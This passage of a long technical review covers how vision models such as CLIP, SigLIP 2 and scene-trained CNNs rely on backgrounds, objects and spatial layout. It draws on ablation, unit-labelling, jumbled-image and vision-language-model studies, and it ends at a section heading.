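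They also tested the maps by gradually replacing the highest-ranked parts of each picture with noise. CLIP's accuracy fell faster than with any other attribution method they tried, so the maps seem to highlight regions that matter to the answer.

Backgrounds drove only 6.7% of errors on CounterAnimal and 9.1% on ImageNet, while confusions between classes that look alike made up 60.4% and 46.6%, respectively. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a drop in accuracy is a poor measure of background reliance.

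Yet their next experiment seems to suggest the opposite. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used the image editor Emu2 to place every object in 20 settings, including a desert, a living room and a railway track. These 33,000 pictures are the core of the COVAR dataset. CLIP's accuracy on them was, on average, 23.78 points lower than on the originals. Accuracy barely changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others.

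### How 6.7% of errors fits with a 23.78-point drop

The 60.4% figure for look-alike confusions and the 6.7% beside it must be shares of CLIP's errors, because CLIP mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs in CounterAnimal and 46.6% of the hard ones. The 23.78 points, by contrast, are a share of all the photographs.

Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard one. Measuring them as a share of all photographs gives a fairer comparison, 2.0% against 3.4%. They therefore account for about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two groups' error rates.

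CLIP's accuracy on the edited pictures was 52.2%, and 15.6% of its errors were background-driven, which is about 7.5% of the pictures. Its accuracy on the originals must have been about 76%. If 9.1% of its errors on the originals were background-driven, the share found for ImageNet as a whole, such errors affected about 2.2% of those pictures. By this estimate, background-driven errors rose by about 5 percentage points while accuracy fell by about 24.

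Most of the remaining difference may come from the editor removing helpful backgrounds. CLIP can recognize a water ouzel, a small bird that lives by streams, from the water around it. If the editor moves the bird to a desert, CLIP has to rely on the bird's appearance and may choose a similar species. The attribution map for that wrong answer would highlight the bird, so the method would record a look-alike confusion, even though CLIP would have been right with the water still there. Because the map shows only what supported the wrong answer, it cannot reveal which missing cue would have prevented it.

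The method may also count too few background-driven errors. The prompt for GroundedSAM covered all "foreground objects", so an error CLIP makes because of a bucket beside an animal does not count as background-driven, although the bucket is context. According to the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), the method blocks patches only in the encoder's last stage. Earlier stages have already passed information between patches, so the patches covering the bird may carry information about the water.

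However, the 23.78 points probably exaggerate the effect of backgrounds. The same supplement reports that 41 people rated the edited pictures 4.86 out of 5 for how well they preserved the object, but changes that people hardly notice can still affect a network. The comparison also lacked a control in which the object was given a different background of its usual kind, such as a swan moved from one lake to another. In ImageNet-9, such a control showed that most of the drop came from cutting and pasting.

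The two results are therefore compatible. In ordinary photographs, the background seldom seems to outweigh the object and lead CLIP to a wrong answer. CLIP probably relies on the background more often to reach a right answer, but nobody can say how much more often without the missing control.

Backgrounds mislead CLIP more when the object is small. When Agarwal and colleagues extended the scenes so the objects took up less of the picture, the share of errors driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. In one example, CLIP recognized an elephant on a railway track but called the same elephant a freight car when it was smaller in the picture.

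Newer models are not consistently better. The table gives results for edited backgrounds with the objects kept at their original size. SigLIP 2 is a 2025 model that, like CLIP, matches images to text.

| Model | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors as a share of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| CLIP trained on the DFN-5B dataset, ViT-H at 378 pixels | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% |
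| SigLIP 2, ViT-SO | 63.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/32 | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3% |

### Remedies and newer models

An obvious remedy is to remove the background before giving the picture to the model. Rubinstein and colleagues did this for a large CLIP model and raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.0%. But they used the correct label to decide which part of the picture to keep, and that label isn't available in practice. Without it, worst-group accuracy reached only 86.8%, and accuracy on ImageNet-9 fell from 91.9% to 88.6%.

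Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, changed the image encoder instead. They started from the observation that the vector CLIP computes for a picture is close to the sum of the vectors for the object and the background. They pasted each object onto *K* random backgrounds and averaged the results to get an "anchor" for that object:

$$\mathbf{a} \approx \mathbf{v}_{\text{object}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{v}^{(k)}_{\text{background}}$$

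As *K* grows, the second term approaches the same average for every object, so it no longer helps to tell objects apart. Zaazou and Thomas then trained the encoder to produce the anchor regardless of the object's background.

They tested the encoder on a harder version of Waterbirds, in which every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird on land. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output and measured worst-group accuracy:

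| Encoder | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Trained to classify the same pasted images in the ordinary way | 71.4% | 76.8% |
| Trained to match the anchors | 91.8% | 92.7% |

The middle row shows that much of the improvement came from seeing birds on random backgrounds, and the rest from the anchors. The test was favourable because the pasted images used the same collections of birds and backgrounds as Waterbirds. Gains on unedited photographs were sometimes smaller. Worst-group accuracy rose by more than 10 points on two pairs of birds from CounterAnimal, and by 30 points for telling cars from trucks in another set of real photographs, although the pasted objects had included no trucks.

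Zaazou and Thomas accept that their encoder becomes worse at recognizing backgrounds in exchange for this improvement. That may not matter for counting birds, but a model that has learned to ignore backgrounds cannot recognize a scene such as a kitchen.

Their tests also show that the problem remains in newer models. Without extra training, SigLIP 2 had a worst-group accuracy of 50.9% on Waterbirds, about the same as guessing between two answers. Such scores depend heavily on the version of the model and probably on the wording of the labels. For CLIP alone, published figures range from 51.3% to 83.6%, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than those between studies.

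VLMs that answer questions can make a related mistake by reporting an absent object because the setting suggests it. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a method for removing such associations from LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In one version, the model is shown a cut-out object, such as a toaster, and asked whether it is there. Training preserves its "yes" answer. When the model is shown the kitchen with the toaster masked out, training makes "yes" less likely. The method reduced invented objects and errors from spurious cues, while overall performance held steady or improved in most tests. These are small models, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

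### What would be spurious for a scene label

None of these remedies applies directly to scene recognition, because the counters and walls of a kitchen are part of what the label describes. But scene labels can have spurious cues too, such as the estate agent's watermark, and models respond to text in images. *From What to How* (2025) identifies over 220 cases in which CLIP fails, and text in the image is one of the four recurring causes. CLIP resisted spurious visual cues better than simpler classifiers did, but it was worse at ignoring text.

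Differences between regions and between richer and poorer households are harder to classify. Suppose half of the training photographs show kitchens, and fitted cupboards appear in 90% of the kitchens and 10% of the other rooms. A model that learns these proportions will give a room without fitted cupboards a 10% chance of being a kitchen. Now suppose people use the model in a region where only 20% of kitchens have fitted cupboards, and nothing else has changed. The chance that a room without them is a kitchen is now 80/(80 + 90), or 47%. The model will miss many kitchens there, even though fitted cupboards are a real part of kitchens and still indicate one when present.

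Whether the cupboards are a spurious cue therefore depends on where people use the model. On the functional account, both rooms are kitchens because people cook in them, so a model that recognizes only the first kind has learned what kitchens look like in one group of homes.

The source of the pictures can matter a great deal. Greene's classifier did far worse on ordinary snapshots than on a collection drawn partly from property websites. But the classifier worked from people's labels instead of the images, so the size of the drop may not apply to neural networks. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of income, region and photographic style.

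A test of scene networks on photographs from richer and poorer homes would face the same difficulty as CounterAnimal. Pictures from poorer homes may show fewer appliances, but they may also be darker or come from cheaper cameras, so it would be unclear which difference caused a lower score. Researchers could compare kitchens from richer and poorer homes that contain the same main objects. If the difference in accuracy disappeared, the objects would be the likely cause, but if it remained, the cause would probably be something else, such as the lighting or the style of the photograph.

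## Whether networks trained on scenes work through objects

A network trained on Places gets one label per photograph, such as "bedroom", and no information about what is in the room. It could learn to recognize bedrooms by their beds, by the shape of the room, or by textures not tied to any particular object. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues investigated this in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), using an AlexNet trained to recognize 205 scene categories from 2.4 million photographs. That network labelled only half of its test photographs correctly, and newer designs have long replaced it, but later researchers built on the methods.

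### Stripping a photograph down

Zhou and colleagues took photographs that the network labelled correctly and removed objects and surfaces one at a time, using outlines that people had drawn for the SUN database. At each step, they removed the object or surface whose loss lowered the score for the correct label the least, and they stopped when the network changed its answer. The remaining parts were roughly the minimum that the network needed to recognize the scene.

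| Scene category | What the stripped-down images kept |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | Bed (87% of images), wall (28%), window (21%) |
| Art gallery | Paintings (81%), pictures (58%) |
| Amusement park | Carousel (75%), ride (64%), roller coaster (50%) |
| Bookstore | Bookcase (96%), books (68%), shelves (67%) |

Walls reveal a lot about the shape of a room, yet the network could usually recognize the scene without them. This is evidence that a bed is nearly enough for the network to label a scene "bedroom", but it doesn't show that the bed was necessary in the original photograph. Suppose either a bed alone or a wardrobe and nightstand together would be enough for that label. If removing the nightstand affects the network's output the least, the procedure removes it first, and after that the network can't recognize the bedroom without the bed.

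### Units that respond to objects

The same researchers then looked at the network's units, the individual filters in its layers. For each unit, they found the 60 pictures that activated it most strongly and showed online workers the parts of those pictures where it was active. The workers named what the parts had in common and marked any that didn't fit.

In the early layers, most of the themes were colours and simple patterns. In the last convolutional layer, many were objects. Fifteen units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. A copy of AlexNet trained on ImageNet had fewer object units, even though its training labels named objects.

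The detected objects were mostly ones that help tell scenes apart. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which that object was the most informative, but at only 0.54 with how often the object appeared in photographs. However, 115 of the layer's 256 units didn't detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues accepted that the network might also use textures or parts of objects.

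### Scoring the match between a unit and a concept

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, replaced the workers' judgement with a score. They studied VGG-16, a deeper CNN than AlexNet, after it had learned the 365 categories of Places365. For each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, they marked the 1% of image positions where the unit was most active. Another program outlined 1,825 concepts in the same images, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. The overlap score compares the two sets of positions:

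$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{positions where the unit is highly active and the concept is present}}{\text{positions where at least one of these is true}}$$

If a unit is highly active at 1,000 positions, airplanes cover 3,000, and the two overlap at 330, the score is 330/(1,000 + 3,000 − 330), or 9.0%.

That was unit 150's actual score for airplanes. The network had learned scene categories such as "airfield" and "hangar", but its training labels didn't identify which photographs contained an airplane. Bau and colleagues used this unit alone to separate ImageNet's airliners and warplanes from its other classes. Its accuracy was 85.6% with both groups weighted equally, so guessing would score 50%.

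A unit counted as matching a concept if the overlap was at least 4%. By that standard, the layer's units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

A threshold of 4% is less lenient than it sounds, because scores can be low for reasons unrelated to the unit. The program that outlined the concepts was inaccurate, with an average overlap of only 23.4% on objects. The scoring also counts each unit as active at only 1% of positions, so its overlap with a surface that covers 10% of them cannot exceed 10%.

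The list of concepts is a bigger problem for comparing objects with layout, because it didn't include properties such as openness or depth. The method could not have identified a unit that responded to those properties, so a large number of object units doesn't show that the network relies more on objects than on layout.

### Switching units off

Bau and colleagues tested whether the network used these units by setting their output to zero, without retraining the network, and measuring how well it could still tell one scene category from all the others. Chance was again 50%. They ranked the units by how much accuracy on the training photographs fell when they removed each one, then measured the effect of removing units on new photographs.

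For "ski resort", the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy across all 365 categories (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other categories showed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a category reduced accuracy on it to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. So a small group of units in this layer was necessary for recognizing a category and nearly sufficient.

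Bau and colleagues conclude that the network breaks scene recognition into simpler problems of detecting objects. The ablations alone don't establish this, because the 20 units were chosen for their importance, not for how well they matched an object. "Object" is also a loose term here, since it includes snow, a material that can cover most of a picture. A unit that responds to snow might contribute information about texture across the whole view.

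In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took a copy of AlexNet trained on Places and removed a single unit that responded to beds. Accuracy fell by 15% for bedrooms and 23% for youth hostels, but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. Earlier researchers had concluded that highly selective units contribute little, but they had looked only at overall accuracy, which hides large losses in a few categories.

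Removing the ten units most important for a category cut accuracy on it by more than 40% on average, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. The damage therefore doesn't come simply from disturbing the network.

Bau and colleagues also altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network labeled it "bedroom", though the changes were too small for a person to see. Activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas at places where the picture showed none of these. Across more than 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those that ablation had shown to be important for the original label or the new one.

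### Whether the units deserve to be called detectors

The 60 pictures that activate a unit most can nearly all show the same thing even if the unit misses most examples of it. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe such a unit in a copy of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Of the 60 pictures that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies. But the collection contained 1,241 pictures of monarchs, so a threshold that admitted only those 60 pictures would miss 95% of the monarchs. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, more than 99% of the pictures admitted showed something other than monarchs.

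The 99% figure makes the unit look worse than it is, because monarchs appeared in only 1,241 of 721,536 pictures. A unit that responded to every monarch and to just 2% of the other pictures would still produce about 14,400 false alarms, or 92% of its responses. The poor hit rate at the strict threshold is harder to dismiss.

Gale and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on scenes. In a copy of VGG-16 trained on Places365, they took seven units classed as bus detectors by their overlap scores and tested them on 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of which were of buses. The best unit responded on average about ten times as strongly to buses as to other things, but only 53 of the 100 pictures that activated it most were labelled as buses. For the other six units, that number ranged from 8 to 45.

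These results are compatible with the airplane unit's 85.6% accuracy because airplanes make up only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the unit misses 14.4% of airplanes and responds to 14.4% of everything else, then in a set with one picture from each class, it would respond to about 1.7 airplanes and 144 other things. The unit carries information about airplanes, but only about 1% of the pictures it responded to would show one.

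Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. They consider it one reasonable standard that a unit should have a threshold at which it gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They interpret the ablation results as showing that a unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in one kind of object than in others. Removing the unit would then hurt the related categories most, even if the unit isn't a detector.

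Despite their objection, the network could still recognize scenes through objects, because several weak units together can identify a bed more reliably than any one of them alone. But a unit's label may poorly describe what the unit contributes. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) examined a ResNet-18, another CNN, trained on Places365. They searched for combinations of concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that matched each unit better than a single concept did. One unit that the simple overlap score had labelled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

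Allowing up to ten concepts per unit raised the average overlap from 5.9% to 9.9%. When Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand, they judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Others responded to a common theme that wasn't an object. One unit's best short description was "cradle or bus or fire escape", but the pictures had vertical rails in common. A method that allowed only one label per unit might have labelled this unit a cradle detector, although the unit responded to a pattern that many objects have.

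In a vision transformer, a newer type of network, each patch of the image can take in information from every other patch, so the place where the network's activity is high may not be what caused it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) studied CLIP with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active for any one image. One feature was active on what looked like the open mouths of roaring faces, but only when the eyes and nose were also visible, which a score based on overlap alone would have missed.

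### What ablation leaves open

Ablation shows only whether a trained network, as it stands, needs a particular unit to give the right answer. Researchers still have to infer what the unit responds to from pictures or overlap scores. If removing the "bed" unit makes the network worse at recognizing bedrooms, it may have lost information about beds or about folded fabric.

Removing a unit, like removing a cue from an image, may have little effect only because the network had a substitute, such as another unit that responded to beds.

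Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that ablation also can't show whether a network had to develop such units, because the rest of the network learned to work with them present. Testing that requires changing the training. For *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained networks with a penalty for units that responded much more to some classes than to others. In a ResNet-20 trained on small pictures of objects, the penalty reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. In a ResNet-18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, it raised accuracy by more than 2%.

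Networks can therefore do well without highly selective units, probably by spreading the same information over many units. These experiments measured selectivity for the classes in the training labels, such as "dog" in a network trained to recognize dogs. A bed unit in a scene network is different, because "bed" is not one of the training labels. Penalizing selectivity for the objects in scenes would be a more direct test.

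### One object shown to a vision-language model

The ablation experiments all used CNNs from 2016 or earlier. More recently, *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) tested two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B, on cut-out objects, much as Wiesmann and Võ tested people. Both models learned from many kinds of images and text, so the study tests whether general models can recognize scenes from objects, not what training on scene labels produces.

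Vilas and colleagues selected 2,392 object-scene pairs from 1,004 images in Greene's collection of labelled photographs. The images fell into eight categories: bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens, living rooms, coasts, forests, mountains and skylines. They left out objects that covered 3% of the image or less and kinds of object that appeared in fewer than ten images. They gave each model the whole photograph and, separately, the object alone on a grey background.

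For each picture, the model chose the scene category from eight options, classified the scene as indoor or outdoor, and identified the object from eight options. The wrong object options were typical of the other seven scene categories.

| Task | LLaVA, whole scene | LLaVA, object only | InternVL, whole scene | InternVL, object only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene category | 96.2% | 58.6% | 97.0% | 53.4% | 12.5% |
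| Name of the object | 62% | 71% | 91% | 76% | 12.5% |

With only the object visible, LLaVA also distinguished indoor from outdoor scenes correctly 93.8% of the time and InternVL 85.0%. One object is often enough for these models, but their accuracy drops by around 40 points without the rest of the scene. It is unclear whether the drop comes from losing the layout or the other objects, because the grey background removed both.

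Some of the errors were reasonable, since a chair cut from a bedroom photograph could just as well have come from a living room. Vilas and colleagues therefore also calculated a relaxed score, which accepted any category in which the object appeared at least once in the collection. This raised accuracy to 85.5% for LLaVA and 84.7% for InternVL. But the relaxed score is very lenient, because random guessing would succeed half the time for an object that appeared in four of the eight categories.

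### Which objects worked

Vilas and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each property of an object affected the chance of a correct answer, $P$:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{frequency} + \beta_2\,\text{specificity} + \beta_3\,\text{size} + \beta_4\,\text{type}$$

The first three properties are measured in standard deviations from the average, and "type" records whether the object was an anchor, such as a stove. A coefficient of 0.78 means that an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{0.78}$, or about 2.2. That would raise a 58.6% chance of a correct answer to about 76%.

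| Property | Scene category: LLaVA | Scene category: InternVL | Indoor or outdoor: LLaVA | Indoor or outdoor: InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.78 | 0.70 | Not significant | −0.25 |
| Frequency | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Size in the picture | 0.51 | 0.57 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

Wiesmann and Võ found that specificity, frequency and size also predicted people's success with single objects. In both studies, whether the object was an anchor made no significant difference after accounting for the other properties. This similarity is weak evidence that VLMs recognize scenes as people do, because any system that guesses an object's most common setting will do better on objects with high specificity, and because Vilas and colleagues had no human answers for the same pictures.

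A model can use different properties of an object for different questions. In the coefficients for indoor and outdoor, an object's size mattered most, while its specificity made no significant difference for LLaVA and slightly reduced InternVL's accuracy.

### Right about the scene, wrong about the object

If the models inferred the scene from the name they gave the object, a wrong name should usually lead to a wrong scene. The wrong names available to them were typical of other scene categories, so this is a fairly demanding test.

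| Model | Scene correct when the object was named correctly | Scene correct when the object was misnamed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 65.6% | 41.8% |
| InternVL | 60.4% | 31.0% |

Both models were clearly better at recognizing scenes when they named the object correctly, but they did much better than chance even when they didn't. Their object and scene answers didn't always fit together. LLaVA's chosen object was plausible in its chosen scene in only 62% of cases, compared with 84% for InternVL.

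Vilas and colleagues infer that the models recognize scenes partly without identifying the object. The models could still be using the object's appearance, though. A model might associate a patch of blue water with a coast even if it calls the water something else. A cut-out also keeps its size and position, which give some information about the layout. Finally, the models were asked about the scene and the object separately, so a model might have recognized the object when asked about the scene but chosen the wrong name when asked about the object.

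A control test gave the models the object's name instead of its picture. InternVL reached 95% on the relaxed score with the name and 85% with the picture, so it had learned which scenes go with which objects but couldn't always retrieve that information from the picture. LLaVA scored 90% with the name and 85% with the picture. The language model that LLaVA is built on scored only 79% from the name.

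### Inside the two models

Vilas and colleagues also measured how much the models' internal representation of an object changed when they removed the background. For each image patch fully inside the object, they compared the model's activity with and without the background using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns of activity point in the same direction. The similarity averaged 0.57 for LLaVA and 0.68 for InternVL.

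In both models, objects whose representations changed less led to more correct answers about the scene, even after Vilas and colleagues accounted for object size. This suggests that some objects carry enough information by themselves, while the representation of others depends on their surroundings. But the objects with more stable representations also tended to be easier to name, so stability may partly reflect how clear or typical the object was.

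Vilas and colleagues also looked for the scene category itself in the image patches. The language model inside a VLM has a final step that converts its activity into scores for words. They applied this step to the patches at every layer and recorded how strongly the three highest-scoring patches favoured the correct label, such as "kitchen". They then used AUC to check whether this score was higher when the model answered correctly. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trial has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

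The AUC for scene categories was already 0.67 in LLaVA's first layer and peaked at about 0.81 in later layers. In InternVL, it rose from 0.63 in the first layer to a peak of about 0.79. The AUC for indoor versus outdoor stayed below chance through most of LLaVA's layers, while in InternVL it started near chance and rose to 0.85. The models therefore don't seem to recognize a kitchen by first classifying the scene as indoor.

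These measurements help explain which objects succeed, but they don't show that the models use the information in the patches. Vilas and colleagues didn't remove it or swap it between images, as Huang and Chang did in their counting experiment. LLaVA may also represent "indoor" in a form that the conversion to words misses.

### Scene training compared with object training

Training the same network once on scenes and once on objects is the most direct way to find out what training on scenes does. Kim and Jang did this with CNNs in *Object and Scene contributions to neural representations in natural images*, a poster presented at a conference in May 2026. They described each photograph by its objects and their relations, and separately by its overall layout, then checked whether photographs that were similar under each description also produced similar activity inside the networks.

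The network trained on scenes matched the object description better, and the layout description less well, than the one trained on objects. One might expect the reverse if recognizing scenes required a network to focus on layout. The result fits the 2014 finding that AlexNet developed more object units when it learned scenes than when it learned objects, possibly because most ImageNet labels require a network to recognize one main object, whereas a network that has to tell kitchens from bathrooms can benefit from representing many objects.

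Kim and Jang call their findings preliminary. Their comparison is also relative, so the scene-trained network could be more object-based than the other and still represent a great deal of layout. Similarity in internal activity doesn't establish which information determines the label. The result would be stronger if removing objects from photographs also lowered the scene-trained network's accuracy more than changing the layout did.

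## How much networks use spatial arrangement

Cutting a photograph of a kitchen into squares and shuffling them preserves pieces of stove, tile and cupboard but destroys the layout of the room. A network that recognizes kitchens by their contents should still recognize the shuffled picture, while one that relies on layout should fail. Researchers have tried versions of this test on people, early image classifiers and neural networks. The results depend on how finely they cut the picture, which category it shows and which model they test.

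### Cut-up and blurred scenes

*Categorization of natural scenes* (Vogel, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2006) used 250 photographs of landscapes without man-made objects. Three groups of 11 people looked at each picture for four seconds and chose from five categories, so guessing would have scored 20%. One group saw the intact pictures, another saw them cut into a 10 × 10 grid with the pieces shuffled, and the third saw them in grey and blurred, which removes detail but keeps the layout.

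| Category | Intact | Cut up and shuffled | Blurred and grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forests | 91.5% | 91.3% | 86.4% |
| Plains | 92.7% | 87.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountains | 90.6% | 73.4% | 81.0% |
| Coasts | 90.4% | 71.8% | 63.3% |
| Rivers and lakes | 82.9% | 36.8% | 53.9% |
| All | 89.7% | 72.7% | 71.6% |

Forests were as easy to recognize cut up as intact, presumably because nearly every piece shows leaves or trunks. Cutting up the images hurt recognition most for rivers and lakes. A piece of water could also come from a coast, and people may need the outline of the shore to tell the difference.

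People scored about the same on average for cut-up and blurred pictures, but finer cuts or heavier blur could have made one score higher than the other. Vogel and colleagues set the blur so that pictures that were both blurred and cut up would be nearly unrecognizable (23% correct in a pilot experiment). The blurred pictures had also lost their colour, while the cut-up ones had kept it. The similar averages therefore don't show that people rely equally on detail and layout. People did much better on intact pictures than on either altered version, so they probably combine detail and layout.

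People might recognize a cut-up scene by mentally reassembling it, or by working out which objects the pieces came from. Parikh (2011), in *Recognizing Jumbled Images*, found that a much simpler rule predicts their answers. She showed jumbled pictures to ten people each, then showed every piece by itself and asked people which category it came from. If $p_b(c)$ is the share of people who assigned piece *b* to category *c*, the total vote for that category across the 36 pieces is

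$$V(c) = \frac{1}{36}\sum_{b=1}^{36} p_b(c),$$

and the rule chooses the category with the most votes.

Suppose a jumbled kitchen has 20 pieces of white tile, which 70% of people label "bathroom" and 30% "kitchen", and 16 pieces of cupboard, which 80% label "kitchen" and 20% "bathroom". Averaged over all 36 pieces, the vote is 0.52 for "kitchen" and 0.48 for "bathroom". With 24 pieces of tile and 12 of cupboard, "bathroom" wins by 0.53 to 0.47, so the rule predicts that people will label this kitchen "bathroom".

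The rule matched people's answers about as often as people agreed with one another. It worked for both the 132 pictures they had recognized correctly and the 28 they had got wrong. A rule that used only the clearest piece did less well, so people seem to pool weak evidence from many pieces. In a separate check on outdoor scenes, discarding three quarters of the pieces did not significantly reduce people's accuracy, so they were probably not reassembling the scenes mentally.

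Parikh kept only pictures on which people largely agreed, and 28 mistakes is a small sample. The vote over separate pieces also describes what people do when they have no layout to use. People were significantly more accurate on intact pictures, which the vote cannot explain.

A simple program that voted in the same way, using the colour and texture of each piece, was about as accurate as people on jumbled outdoor scenes and objects. Parikh concluded that programs already used local detail well and fell short of people on intact pictures because they handled global information badly. Borji and Itti (2014), in *Human vs. computer in scene and object recognition*, tested 14 classifiers from before the spread of neural networks on her pictures. The classifiers did about as well as people on jumbled outdoor scenes, worse on indoor ones, and mostly better on objects. But they had an advantage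 because, unlike the people, they had trained on jumbled pictures.

### Networks that ignore position

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built neural networks called BagNets that work much like Parikh's vote. A BagNet takes small patches from all over a picture, computes separately how strongly each patch suggests each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and averages the results. The average doesn't depend on the order of the patches, so the network cannot use their positions. Brendel and Bethge point out that five separate wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

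With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of a picture, the network's five best guesses included the right class 87.6% of the time. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, it matched AlexNet at about 80.5%. Much of ImageNet can therefore be classified without knowing how the parts of an object fit together, let alone the parts of a room. The network also relied on some spurious cues. It often recognized the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people photograph the fish while holding it up.

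A BagNet's accuracy doesn't show whether ordinary networks also ignore arrangement, so Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on photographs turned into textures, which kept local features but scrambled their positions. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the textures hard to recognize. This is a favourable case for VGG-16, because the method nearly preserves the features that the network computes. The method did not work on some newer network designs.

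They also covered patches of a picture one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effect of covering several well-separated patches is exactly the sum of their separate effects. VGG-16 came close to this sum for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks departed further from it. These deeper networks were combining information across the picture, so even in 2019 the best networks resembled BagNets least.

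### Is a scene network object-centered?

All of these networks had learned to name objects. In *How Is Scene Recognition in a Convolutional Network Related to that ...*, Sharma and Tripp (2016) instead studied a copy of AlexNet trained on 205 scene categories from Places. They asked whether such a network is object-centered, relying on objects and local detail, or space-centered, relying on layout.

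One study slid a black square over a photograph of a bedroom and found that a scene-recognition network's score for "bedroom" fell most when the square covered large parts of the bed. Blurring 50 photographs from various categories quickly lowered the network's confidence, even though a blurred picture keeps its layout. The study also tested the network on ten photographs from each of four categories. The network never confused forest paths with corridors, which have a similar shape but different contents, but it labelled three of the ten classrooms as conference rooms, which have similar contents.

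Sharma and Tripp concluded that the network was more object-centered than space-centered. The confusions only weakly support this. The spatial envelope uses no objects, but it would not confuse a forest path with a corridor either, because it begins by separating natural places from man-made ones. Classrooms and conference rooms also tend to have similar layouts, so either cue could explain why the network mixed them up. The blurring shows that the network needed fine detail, but fine detail includes texture as well as objects. A network trained on few blurred pictures may also fail on them for that reason alone.

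### Two sets of furniture in two arrangements

A cleaner design changes objects and arrangement separately. Tang, Chin and colleagues (2022) did this with computer-generated rooms in *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation in convolutional neural networks*, published in *PLOS ONE*. Each room held a set of four pieces of furniture, such as a lamp, a chair, a television on a stand and a rug. A second set had a different piece of each kind. Placing both sets in the same two arrangements gave four pictures, and the main collection had 15 such groups of four.

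Tang and colleagues fed the pictures to AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, a CNN with unusually many connections between its layers. All four had learned the scene categories of Places365. At six or seven layers of each network, they measured the distance between the patterns of activity that two pictures produced. $D_{\text{object}}$ is the average distance between pictures with different furniture in the same arrangement, and $D_{\text{arrangement}}$ is the average distance between pictures with the same furniture in different arrangements. Their object dominance index compares the two:

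$$\text{index} = \frac{D_{\text{object}} - D_{\text{arrangement}}}{D_{\text{object}} + D_{\text{arrangement}}}$$

The index is 1 if a layer responds only to the change of furniture and −1 if it responds only to the change of arrangement. For example, distances of 0.2 for furniture and 0.3 for arrangement give (0.2 − 0.3)/(0.2 + 0.3) = −0.2.

In all four networks, the early layers responded more to arrangement (a negative index) and the last layer responded more to the identity of the furniture (a positive index), although AlexNet's last value narrowly missed statistical significance. Copies trained on ImageNet's objects showed much the same pattern, so training on scenes did not make the networks more sensitive to arrangement.

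Part of the pattern comes from the networks' design, and training added to it. The index also began below zero and rose in untrained copies with random connections, but in most of them it did not become positive. Pooling, which merges activity from neighbouring positions, gradually discards information about where things are.

However, the late layers still responded to the objects' positions relative to one another, even though they had become partly insensitive to the position of the whole group. Tang and colleagues also moved all the furniture sideways together, which changes every object's position in the picture but not the arrangement. The early layers responded more strongly to this shift than to a rearrangement, while the last layers did the reverse.

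### From a change in activity to a change in the answer

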